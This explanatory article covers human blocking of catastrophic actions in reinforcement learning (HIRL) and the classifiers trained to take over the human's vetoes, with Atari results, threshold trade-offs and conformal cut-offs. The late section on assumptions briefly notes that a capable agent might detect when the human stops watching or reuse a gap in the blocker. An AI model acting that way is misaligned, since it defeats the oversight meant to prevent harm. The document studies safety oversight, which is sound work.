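# Human blocking of catastrophic actions during reinforcement learning, and classifiers trained to take over from the human

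## What problem is human blocking meant to solve?

Human blocking is meant to keep a program from causing serious harm during reinforcement learning, in which the program improves by trying actions and getting a score for the results. A person watches each action the program proposes and vetoes the dangerous ones before they take effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known form of the method, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL). HIRL adds a second stage in which a classifier learns from the person's vetoes and takes over, because nobody can watch a program for the 100 million steps that training may take.

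### Learning by trying

The learner in reinforcement learning is an agent, a program that observes its situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened. It repeats this many thousands of times. For example, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, put an agent in a Renault Twizy, a small two-seat electric car, and let it learn to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The state was the picture from one forward-facing camera, plus the car's speed and steering angle. An action was a steering command and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and a run ended whenever the safety driver took control, so the agent scored best by going as far as it could before the driver intervened.

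The agent's rule for turning states into actions is its policy. In the Twizy the policy started out random. Training changes it so as to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). At $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximizes only the next reward. As a rule of thumb, an agent with $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ looks about $T$ steps ahead, or ten steps for the Twizy ($\gamma = 0.9$) and a hundred for the agents in the HIRL experiments ($\gamma = 0.99$).

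Researchers usually write all this down as a Markov decision process, the tuple

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ gives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a car, $\mathcal{T}$ covers the physics of the road and the behaviour of other road users. The agent initially knows neither $\mathcal{T}$ nor $\mathcal{R}$.

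A model-based agent first learns $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{R}$, then plans with them. A model-free agent instead uses the actions it has tried to estimate directly how much return each action brings in each state, and comes to prefer the actions with the highest estimates. Kendall and colleagues chose a model-free method for the Twizy. They argue that model-free methods are very general, while a model-based agent can be only as good as its model, though it usually needs less data. HIRL can be used with either kind of agent, but Saunders and colleagues based both their argument and their experiments on model-free agents.

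Both kinds of agent have to explore, because an agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would never find out that another was better. The simplest way to explore is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, under which the agent acts at random with a small probability $\epsilon$. One of the HIRL agents, which learned the arcade game Space Invaders, acted entirely at random for its first 25,000 steps. Its exploration rate then fell gradually to 1% and stayed there. The Twizy's agent explored by adding random noise to its steering and speed commands.

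### Poor actions and catastrophic ones

A car learning to drive by trial and error may steer randomly at first, which is tolerable on an empty lane with someone ready to grab the wheel, but less so near a school. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic because no later improvement makes up for it, whereas driving at walking pace while learning is only poor performance that training will fix.

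An action counts as catastrophic if the overseer would block it, so nobody has to write down in advance what the category contains. *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, a set of slides by Evans, one of the HIRL researchers, gives a looser definition, in which a catastrophic action is one the agent should take with probability below some tiny $\epsilon$. Its examples are physical harm, psychological manipulation and breaking laws or moral rules. It would be hard to write a formula for manipulation, but a person may still recognise it. The drawback of defining catastrophes by what the overseer would block is that a dangerous action doesn't count as one if the overseer fails to see the danger.

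*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm. Both definitions usually cover hitting a pedestrian, but they differ on things like an offensive message, which an overseer may refuse outright even though the damage is small and temporary.

### Why trial and error needs errors

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects that estimate:

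$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. If the estimates are stored in a table, the entry for "accelerate" at "pedestrian ahead" keeps its initial value until the car accelerates with a pedestrian ahead. A neural network can generalize from similar cases, so a car that has hit a traffic cone might also be less likely to accelerate toward people, but it has to hit the cone first. Saunders and colleagues therefore claim that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action, or one like it, and been penalized for it.

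An agent may avoid a catastrophic action by luck, but this becomes less likely the longer it explores. Suppose the car has five possible actions at a crossing, one of them fatal, and picks an action at random one time in a hundred. Even if it already rates the fatal action worst, it will pick that action by chance once in 500 crossings on average. The probability that it never does so in a thousand crossings is about 13.5 percent.

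Theoretical work finds the same problem in a much more general form. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. Such an agent can never rule out that some neglected course of action is better, so it has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, unless the agent can get near-maximal reward forever, any given event will eventually either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Much of the field avoids this result by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, so that every mistake is recoverable. The theorem concerns an extremely ambitious kind of agent, unlike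 a lane-following car, but it does suggest that cleverer exploration alone will not remove the problem.

Where this problem can be solved, the solution depends on knowledge from outside the agent's own trials. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) states formally that an agent starting with no information cannot, with high probability, stay within a safety limit throughout exploration. The practical question is where the outside knowledge should come from.

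### Penalties, simulators, demonstrations and rules

A penalty larger than any return a driving agent could otherwise collect would give it an incentive not to hit anyone, but the agent would not learn about the penalty until after a collision. One collision is also unlikely to be enough. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders expects that the agent would need to run people over many times before it learned, and that it could later forget and need to relearn in the same way. Learning this way may be acceptable on a test track with foam dummies.

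Penalties work better when the agent has a model of its environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) describes an agent that can check whether a state is safe by querying a user-supplied function, and that looks a few steps ahead using a learned model. With a large enough penalty and an accurate model, the agent could in theory avoid violations altogether, because it is penalized for actions it only imagines. Saunders and colleagues mention the same hope, and compare such an agent to chemists who know to avoid a substance that no human has ever been exposed to. But the agent has to learn its model from safe regions and then rely on it at the edge of dangerous ones, where it may be inaccurate.

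Simulation lets an agent make its errors where they do no harm, but how well this works depends heavily on the task. Kendall and colleagues found that their agent could learn lane following in a simulator within ten training episodes, and they reused the simulator's settings on the real car. An empty country road is easy to simulate. Even so, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, list lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and sensor noise among the differences that degrade simulator-trained driving policies on real roads. Saunders and colleagues see people as the deeper obstacle, because a simulator would have to reproduce how a person changes strategy in response to the machine. That would amount to solving a major open problem in AI, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. *Absolutist AI* (2023) adds that an agent that keeps exploring after it leaves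 the sandbox brings back the original danger.

An agent can also start with imitation learning, which trains its first policy on human demonstrations. Saunders and colleagues grant that this is far safer than starting from a random policy, but they argue that any gap between the person and the copy can produce an unsafe action, and that using reinforcement learning afterwards to improve the copy can bring back catastrophic behaviour. Kendall and colleagues add that no set of demonstrations contains every situation a car may meet. Imitation helps most where a person knows an easily learned policy that stays well away from danger, as might be the case for motorway cruising. Saunders and colleagues suggest combining it with HIRL.

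Saunders and colleagues note in a footnote that hand-written rules do not scale to complex domains in which accidents are diverse. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), see more use for them. A robot helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy and gains height whenever the ground is too close, and such rules are often enough in real projects. They work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent that runs a power grid or takes part in search and rescue can fail in too many ways to list. Designers can write a rule that stops a car from leaving the road, but probably not one that covers everything a child might do beside it.

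### What a veto asks of a person

All four remedies require someone to specify something in advance, whether a model, a simulated world, a good policy or a list of dangers, whereas a veto requires a judgement about one action in one situation. Saunders says in the *Q&A with William Saunders* that it is often easier to check whether an action is safe than to say which action is best. For example, a reviewer can stop an abusive chatbot reply without being able to write a witty one. Saunders and colleagues think that live monitoring could have prevented the failure of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down.

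Self-driving cars already work this way, with a human driver who takes over when the system seems about to do badly, much as a licensed driver sits beside a learner. The driver's limits shaped the training in the Twizy experiment, where Kendall and colleagues had to balance useful exploration noise against the safety driver's comfort, because wilder noise tries out more of the possible situations but gentler noise is easier to anticipate. Their driver stepped in once the car had left its lane and could not recover. A HIRL overseer acts earlier, replacing the proposed action with another that only needs to be safe. This demands less of the human than the scheme of Li and colleagues, where the person who takes over must also drive well because the agent learns to copy what they do.

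Checking an agent's actions is easier than choosing them only if the danger is visible in time. Saunders concedes that even safety drivers can struggle to notice a problem and react to it. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that an agent may explore too often, or too fast, for human checks to be practical. The learned classifier in HIRL addresses the problem of frequency. It is harder to tell whether a person can ever safely hand over. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that may ask a mentor for help, and prove that in the worst case it must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They also prove that if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, and the mentor's behaviour is of a learnable kind, both the need for help and the extra risk shrink towards zero over time.

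### No catastrophes, or few

Saunders and colleagues count an agent as safe only if it never takes a catastrophic action during training. Much of the later work uses a weaker requirement, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must stay at or below a budget $d$. If a collision costs 1, the budget is 0.1 and there is no discounting, a policy that collides once every ten episodes on average meets this requirement.

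*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent that already knows a strictly safe policy can learn with zero violations, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Without such a policy, the paper only bounds the violations. A violation here means exceeding the budget, so harm within the budget does not count.

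*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) gives a more recent guarantee of this type. Its agent, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come. It follows its own policy while the sum is below the budget $d$, and otherwise switches to a cautious policy supplied beforehand. With high probability, every training episode then stays within the budget. If $d$ is zero, however, the sum can never be below it, so the agent always follows the cautious policy and tries nothing new.

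When even a single hazardous action must be prevented, engineers still tend to include something that can block individual actions. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), on lane changing, notes that constrained optimisation can lower long-term cost without preventing individual hazardous actions early in training, and has a teacher agent intervene instead. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for robots that learn in the real world, lets a learned agent decide when to step in and what to do, and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

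## How does the scheme work, step by step?

HIRL adapts a more general framework that two of its researchers, Stuhlmüller and Evans, had published with others six months earlier. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) designed that framework, described in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, so that a person could guide any learning agent without knowing how it works inside. They put a program between the agent and its environment, and the person acts only through that program. HIRL keeps this arrangement and uses a real person.

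### A program between agent and environment

Abel and colleagues treat the agent as a function $L$ that takes in a state and a reward and returns an action. The person is a function $H$ that takes in some information and returns advice. The program in the middle, which they call a protocol program, has the same form as the agent:

$$P : (s, r) \mapsto a$$

It can therefore take the agent's place and call on $L$ and $H$ as needed. The simplest protocol program passes everything through unchanged. Others add a bonus to the rewards, remove distracting details from the state, or connect the agent to a simulator until the person judges the agent ready for the real environment.

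Since $P$ does not use the internals of $L$, researchers can swap one learning algorithm for another without redesigning the person's part. For the same reason, the agent cannot send the person informative queries, and the person cannot fit the advice to what the agent has already learned.

Abel and colleagues block actions with a protocol they call action pruning, which they illustrate with a small grid containing a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. Suppose the agent is in cell 33 and tries to move right, into lava. The person blocks the move by sending nothing to the environment. The program then reports to the agent that it is still in cell 33 and gives it a reward of −200 or worse. The program also stores the pair (33, right) in a table so it can block that move itself next time. Once the table contains every catastrophic pair, the person can stop watching.

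The person does not need to know the task well for this to work. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best return the agent could get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $Q_H(s,a)$ be the person's estimate of it, which is never wrong by more than $\beta$. The program blocks an action whenever

$$Q_H(s,a) < \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta.$$

The best action always passes this test, because its estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and the estimate of any other action is at most $\beta$ too high. An action that passes can be at most $4\beta$ worse than the best one, because the two estimates differ by up to $2\beta$ and each may be off by $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, the program would block every step into the lava and still allow moves that only waste a little time. The proof bounds the loss from a single action, although the paper states the result for the agent's whole policy. An agent that lost $4\beta$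 at every step could lose up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is $400\beta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Abel and colleagues tried pruning in two small experiments. The first used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong in which the agent receives a few numbers instead of a picture, and counted moving the paddle above a speed limit as a catastrophe. After 400,000 actions, an agent without pruning performed almost as well as one with it, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. In the second experiment, a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid had to deliver a passenger, and pruning blocked any attempt to drop the passenger in the wrong place. Two different learning algorithms both improved with pruning, one of them by a large margin. In both experiments, a program with the rule built in did all the blocking, so neither tested whether a person could do it or whether a classifier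 could learn to do it from a person.

A table of forbidden pairs also stops being useful when the state is a video image, because the same image may never come up again. In an appendix, Abel and colleagues propose replacing the table with a classifier. The person labels actions by blocking or allowing them, trains the classifier on the labels, and tests it on examples kept out of training. The classifier takes over if it passes; otherwise, the person goes on labelling. HIRL implements this plan.

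### One step under the overseer

At each step of HIRL the agent is in state $s$ and proposes an action $a$. The overseer looks at both before anything happens. If the action is acceptable, it goes to the environment and the agent gets the ordinary reward. If $(s,a)$ is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead, and the agent gets a penalty $r^*$ in place of the reward that $a^*$ earned:

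$$(\text{action executed},\ \text{reward received}) = \begin{cases} (a,\ \mathcal{R}(s,a)) & \text{if the overseer allows } a \\ (a^*,\ r^*) & \text{if the overseer blocks } a \end{cases}$$

In either case the system stores $(s,a)$ with a label that records whether the overseer blocked it.

In the lava grid, the program could leave the agent where it was because nothing else was moving. A ball or a car keeps moving while the overseer decides, so the environment needs some action, which $a^*$ supplies. Evans walks through two frames of Pong in the 2017 slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*. The researchers had declared the bottom of the screen off limits. In the first frame, the agent proposes "down", and the overseer allows it. In the next, the agent proposes "down" again, but the paddle is now too close to the forbidden zone, so the overseer blocks the action and sends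 "up" instead. The agent then observes that its paddle has moved up and receives a penalty for proposing "down".

The agent thus learns from a slightly false record, which pairs the action it proposed with the next state produced by a different action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways of handling this. The one closest to HIRL keeps the proposed action in the record and adds a penalty to the real reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the part of the agent that estimates returns learn from the executed action.

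### The three stages

In the first stage, the oversight phase, a newly initialised agent played the game for about 4.5 hours while a person checked every frame. Two of the researchers, Saunders and Sastry, did the checking. They slowed the game down to give themselves time to react, and Evans says they checked 10,000 to 20,000 frames.

The overseer can only label actions the agent attempts, and blocking can keep the agent away from situations the overseer needs to label. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from beneath a row of three protective barriers, and the researchers counted shooting a barrier as catastrophic. The agent starts on the left. After the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it never received a penalty, and did not go near the other two for many episodes. Saunders and colleagues estimated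 that the overseer would have needed 70 hours to collect examples from all three barriers. They instead started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, and returned to the normal starting position after the oversight phase.

In the second stage, the researchers paused the game and trained the blocker on the stored labels. In the third, the same agent went on learning for 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed. The blocker fully replaced the human overseer: it blocked actions, substituted others and applied penalties. Saunders and colleagues suggest returning to human oversight from time to time, because an improving agent reaches situations that did not come up in the first few hours.

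### Inside the blocker

The blocker is a small convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small filters to find local patterns. It takes one colour frame of the game, reduced to 105 × 80 pixels. The agents in Pong and Road Runner, the third game, had only a 42 × 42 greyscale frame, so the blocker gets about 14 times as many numbers per frame. But it receives no earlier frames, while the agents either had a memory or received the last four frames together. A single frame does not show how fast something is moving. This makes no difference when checking whether a paddle is near the bottom of the screen, but it could matter when the danger is a moving pursuer.

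After the last filter layer, the network adds the agent's proposed action to the features it has extracted from the image. The action is represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen action. Further layers combine the action with the image features, since "down" may be catastrophic in a position where "up" is fine. For Pong, Saunders and colleagues used two filter layers with four filters each and two hidden layers of ten units. For the other two games, they used four filter layers with 16 filters each and two hidden layers of 20 units.

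The output is a score $p$ between 0 and 1 for how likely the overseer would be to block the action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the overseer blocked the action and 0 otherwise. For a blocked action, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes count for the most.

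Because catastrophes are rare, this loss is misleading if every example counts equally. During the Pong oversight phase, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so a network that classified everything as safe would have been right 99.4 percent of the time. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, the researchers weighted the examples so that blocked and allowed actions had equal total weight. They also corrected the labels for these two games by hand, partly by looking at frames where the trained blocker disagreed with the overseer.

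### What happens instead of the blocked action

A complete imitation of the overseer would include the choice of $a^*$ as well as the decision to block. Saunders and colleagues left this out, because they thought it would complicate the learning problem without changing their conclusions. They used a different shortcut for each game:

- In Pong, the blocker always substituted "up". This is safe in every position, because the forbidden zone is at the bottom.
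- In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's action but removed "fire" from it. An agent that wanted to move left and shoot just moved left.
- In Road Runner, it made the agent choose again, with a penalty for each rejected choice. To make sure that something was always available, it never blocked the action with the lowest score.

The fixed substitute is the simplest, but it requires an action that is safe everywhere, and many tasks have none. Braking is usually a good default for a car, but not on a railway crossing. Choosing again doesn't require a safe default, but if every option is dangerous, the agent still takes the least alarming one.

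Krasowski and colleagues compared similar designs on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a small drone. Replacing unsafe actions outright worked best on average across five learning algorithms, and an extra penalty for each replacement improved training further. They also note that, as a side effect, an agent with a fixed fallback tries it far more often than its own policy would.

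Unlike HIRL's blocker, their safety checks use a model of the system's dynamics to verify that an action is safe, and they reject any action they cannot verify. They may stop safe actions, but they never let a dangerous one through as long as the model covers everything that can really happen. Krasowski and colleagues say that the approach does not apply where no such model exists. HIRL needs no such model, but because it relies only on a person's judgements, its blocker can miss dangerous actions.

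### How many catastrophes get through

Misses that look negligible for a classifier can add up over a long training run. Let $N$ be the number of frames, $q$ the fraction of frames on which the agent proposes a catastrophic action, and $m$ the blocker's miss rate, which is the fraction of those proposals that it lets through. Then

$$\text{expected catastrophes} = N \times q \times m.$$

Suppose an agent trains for 100 million frames and attempts a catastrophic action once every 100,000 frames, about as often as the Pong agent did after it had learned the game. It will make 1,000 attempts, and a blocker that misses 1 percent of them will let about 10 through. If the misses are independent, the chance of a run with no catastrophes is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. To have a 95 percent chance of no catastrophes, the blocker could miss only about one attempt in 20,000.

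The miss rate depends on the cut-off, the score above which the blocker refuses an action. The table continues the example with invented but plausible error rates:

| Cut-off | Miss rate | Expected catastrophes | False-alarm rate | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 50 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2 million |
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 20% | 20 million |

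Lowering the cut-off makes the blocker refuse more actions, both safe and catastrophic, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains the same trade-off with a spam filter, where a high cut-off can make sense because losing a real email may be worse than letting some spam through. For a blocker, missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a safe action, but the cut-off can still be too low. In the last row, the blocker overrides one safe action in five, and the agent may no longer be able to learn the task.

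Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low cut-off, accepting many false alarms, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn. They used the catastrophes they had gathered to choose a cut-off that should give no misses, according to the 2018 published summary of their work. In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophe got past the blocker. According to an early draft of the HIRL paper that Evans reproduces, the Pong blocker also stopped some safe moves, and its agent scored slightly lower than one that received penalties but was free to cause catastrophes.

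A low cut-off only helps if catastrophic actions score higher than most safe ones. If the network gives some unfamiliar kind of catastrophe a score of 0.0001, a cut-off low enough to catch it would block almost everything else too. The misses would also not be independent, because an agent that has found a gap can use it repeatedly.

A perfect test score is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a blocker catches all $n$ catastrophes in a test set, we can be 95 percent confident only that its miss rate is below roughly $3/n$. The Pong overseer labelled 120 catastrophes. Even if all of them had gone into the test set, a perfect score would have been compatible with a miss rate of 2.5 percent, or 25 missed catastrophes in the example above. Ruling out miss rates above one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 labelled catastrophes.

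### Setting the cut-off with a guarantee

Later researchers have set the cut-off with a statistical procedure called conformal prediction instead of tuning it by hand. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used it to tune warning systems for drivers and for a robot gripper, and showed that about $1/\varepsilon$ data points are enough to guarantee a miss rate of $\varepsilon$.

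*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) sets out the current form of the method for learned safety filters, which check an agent's actions and can block them. The engineer takes $n$ unsafe actions that the filter has not been trained on and records their scores. To keep the probability of letting a new unsafe action through at or below $\delta$, the engineer computes $k = \delta(n+1)$, rounded down, and sets the cut-off at the $k$-th lowest recorded score. With 99 unsafe actions and $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 5, so the cut-off is the fifth-lowest score.

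The number of examples limits how strict the guarantee can be, since $k$ has to be at least 1. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the smallest miss rate that $N$ unsafe examples can enforce as $1/(N+1)$. For Pong's 120 catastrophes, again supposing the researchers had kept all of them out of training, that would be 0.8 percent, which would still allow about eight catastrophes in 1,000 attempts. The cut-off would be the lowest score any of the 120 received, which is close to what Saunders and Sastry were aiming for by hand.

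The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can give a worse cut-off. It requires new unsafe actions to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and training tends to break this condition because the agent keeps changing what it does. Conformal prediction is a clear improvement on trial and error for setting the cut-off, but it still needs many representative examples of catastrophes.

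### What the scheme takes for granted

The steps so far require events to be slow enough for a person to intervene. Saunders and colleagues slowed down the Atari games, which can run at any speed. They accept that this requirement rules out real-world tasks that are fast by nature, and they warn that slowing down even a computer task may make the agent's learning impractically slow.

Research on partly automated cars gives a sense of how long people take to intervene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an analysis of 520 cases in which a car asked its driver to take over. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate input, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres in that time. Some drivers took far longer, so a system that allows for the average driver will fail many others. These drivers were responding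 to an alert, whereas a HIRL overseer has to notice the danger without one, though watching continuously should help.

The overseer must also recognise every catastrophic action before its outcome. Evans, in *Modular (“agent-agnostic”) Human-in-the-loop RL*, lists early recognition as an assumption and puts a question mark next to the requirement that the human make no mistakes. A partial remedy is to block well before the action becomes dangerous. This leaves room for human error, and "never go near the edge" may be an easier rule for a classifier to learn than the exact point of no return. However, it only works if the overseer knows where the danger begins, and by the time anything looks wrong, it may be too late to save a heavy or fast-moving car.

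Saunders says in the *Q&A with William Saunders* that HIRL could still work when the agent's actions can affect the overseer, as long as the overseer can block any action that would harm or manipulate them or interfere with the channel through which they give their decisions.

Finally, the blocker has to stay in place permanently, because the agent may keep exploring and may forget what it was penalised for. Evans adds that a more capable agent might work out when the human has stopped watching. The agent gains nothing by waiting for that moment if the blocker keeps stopping the same actions, but this holds only while the blocker is as reliable as the person it replaced. In the *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders doubts that a complete handover will be possible in many domains, because an agent may first try some kinds of action late in training. In those domains, either a person has to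 keep watching throughout, or the system has to detect new situations and call the person back.

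## Did it work in games with simple catastrophes?

HIRL worked in Pong and Space Invaders. Saunders and colleagues recorded no catastrophes in either game with HIRL, and both agents still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The result is narrow, mainly because the researchers picked catastrophes that a small classifier could easily learn to recognise.

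### What counted as a catastrophe

Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, and researchers routinely let agents die millions of times while learning. Saunders and colleagues therefore chose one event in each game to prohibit: entering the zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, which carries no penalty in the ordinary game, and shooting the barriers in Space Invaders. A Space Invaders player can gain an advantage by cutting a slit in a barrier and firing through it, but the agents didn't seem to use that strategy, and banning it didn't visibly lower their scores.

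Both events are locally avoidable, meaning the agent can prevent them by changing its action just beforehand, either by moving the paddle up or by not firing the gun. The researchers used only catastrophes of this kind, so an overseer had to recognise imminent danger but didn't need to be skilled at the game.

### The agents and the two comparisons

The Pong agent learned with A3C, an algorithm that runs several copies of an agent in parallel and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. The Space Invaders agent used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning in which one neural network picks the next action that looks best and a second network estimates its value, which keeps the estimates from becoming too high.

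The researchers compared HIRL with two alternatives. In the "no oversight" condition, nobody blocked or penalised the agent. In the "reward shaping" condition, the agent began under a human overseer and afterwards received a penalty for each catastrophic action, but nothing blocked the action. Such an agent is bound to cause a few catastrophes, but with a large enough penalty, the rate should in principle fall quickly to zero.

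For Pong, Saunders and colleagues made the penalty 46 points larger than the best score an agent achieved without oversight. A game ends with a score between −21 and +21, so entering the forbidden zone could gain the agent at most 42 points, which is less than the penalty.

They could not do this in Space Invaders, because their version of DQN clipped every reward to +1 or −1. Clipping helps one set of training settings work across games with very different scoring, but it also means that the worst penalty is no bigger than the reward for hitting one alien. An agent that hits an alien every ten steps has a discounted return of about 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$, against a penalty of 1. A forbidden shot is worth firing if it leads to two extra hits within 68 steps, since

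$$2 \times 0.99^{68} \approx 1.01 > 1.$$

The Space Invaders comparison therefore tests a weak penalty and doesn't show whether a suitably large one would have worked. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a modified DQN might cope with larger penalties, but they warn that deep reinforcement learning does not always handle extreme rewards well.

### Results

The figures for the two comparison conditions in this table are approximate upper limits, taken from the scales of Saunders and colleagues' published graphs.

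| | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | A3C | Double DQN |
| Training shown | 16 million frames | 7 million frames |
| Catastrophes, no oversight | up to 800,000 | up to 1,000,000 |
| Catastrophes, reward shaping | up to 80 | up to 180,000 |
| Catastrophes, HIRL | 0 | 0 |

The totals without oversight show that agents don't avoid these events by accident, but those totals are easy to improve on. The Pong agent had no reason to stay out of the zone. The Space Invaders agent had a reason to spare its barriers but never became good enough at the game to discover it.

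Reward shaping is the more informative comparison, and it gave very different results in the two games. In Pong, 80 catastrophes in 16 million frames would be one in every 200,000 frames, which is a large improvement. In an early draft of the paper, which Evans reproduces, the count is in the hundreds. The rate did not appear to be heading for zero, which the researchers attribute to the agent forgetting what it had been penalised for. In Space Invaders, the penalised agent may have shot its barriers as often as once every 39 frames. The weak penalty probably explains much of the difference between the games, although the learning algorithms differed too.

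*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with a penalty about as weak as the one in Space Invaders. It trained agents to cross a small grid with slippery ground and lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for slipping into the lava. The unprotected agent reached a reasonable score but kept falling in throughout training. Agents with a shield, a program that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a set threshold, fell in only a few times and scored well early on.

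HIRL's record of zero catastrophes is impressive, but it rests on a limited number of trials. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, or roughly 160 times in 16 million frames. It made more attempts while it was still learning, perhaps as many as a thousand. By the $3/n$ rule for perfect test scores, a run of this length without a catastrophe is compatible with a true miss rate between 0.2 and 2 percent.

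### Did blocking get in the way of learning?

Blocking changes how the game responds to the agent's actions, so "down" sometimes moves the paddle up. Saunders and colleagues thought this might make the games harder to learn, but they saw no sign of it. They report that the HIRL agents improved faster than the penalised agents and earned much higher rewards overall.

The comparison makes HIRL look somewhat better than it was. The scale for Space Invaders rewards runs from −400 to 0, although the game never takes points away, so the plotted rewards evidently include the penalties. An agent that constantly shoots its barriers will look bad on such a graph even if it is shooting plenty of aliens. The results for Pong are more modest in the draft that Evans reproduces. The blocked and penalised agents mastered the game equally fast, but the blocked one finished with a slightly lower score. Both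 took longer than an agent playing without the extra rule. It is safest to conclude that blocking hurt performance little or not at all compared with penalties.

Later theory helps to explain why the cost should be small. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study a perfect safety filter, which replaces an action only if it would take the agent out of the set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Writing $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the filter sends on, the agent in effect learns in a new environment with transition probabilities

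$$P_\phi(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)).$$

The environment with the filter is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes in general also converges here. The filter never alters a safe action, so every safe policy remains available to the agent, and the best policy with the filter earns as much as the best safe policy without it. The proof assumes that the filter makes no errors and does not change over time. A blocker that sometimes stops safe actions does not meet this condition, and one would expect a loss like the slightly lower Pong score.

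Oh and colleagues also tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks. Their filter checked each action by simulating what would follow, and it could always fall back on stopping the car. They counted no violations in five runs of each task, and the final scores matched or beat those of unfiltered agents. On one task, driving fast around a circle inside a walled square, the filtered agent also learned faster, plausibly because it wasted less time on crashes. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found similar benefits with a small drone. Filtering its actions during training removed violations and reduced the experience the agent needed.

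Atari provides weaker evidence of the same kind. In *Guardian*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pass the agent's actions through a module that lets only rule-abiding ones reach the game, and report an average score 45 percent above earlier methods of the same type. They also changed how the agent samples its training data, so the gain can't all be attributed to the module.

### The same blocker with other agents

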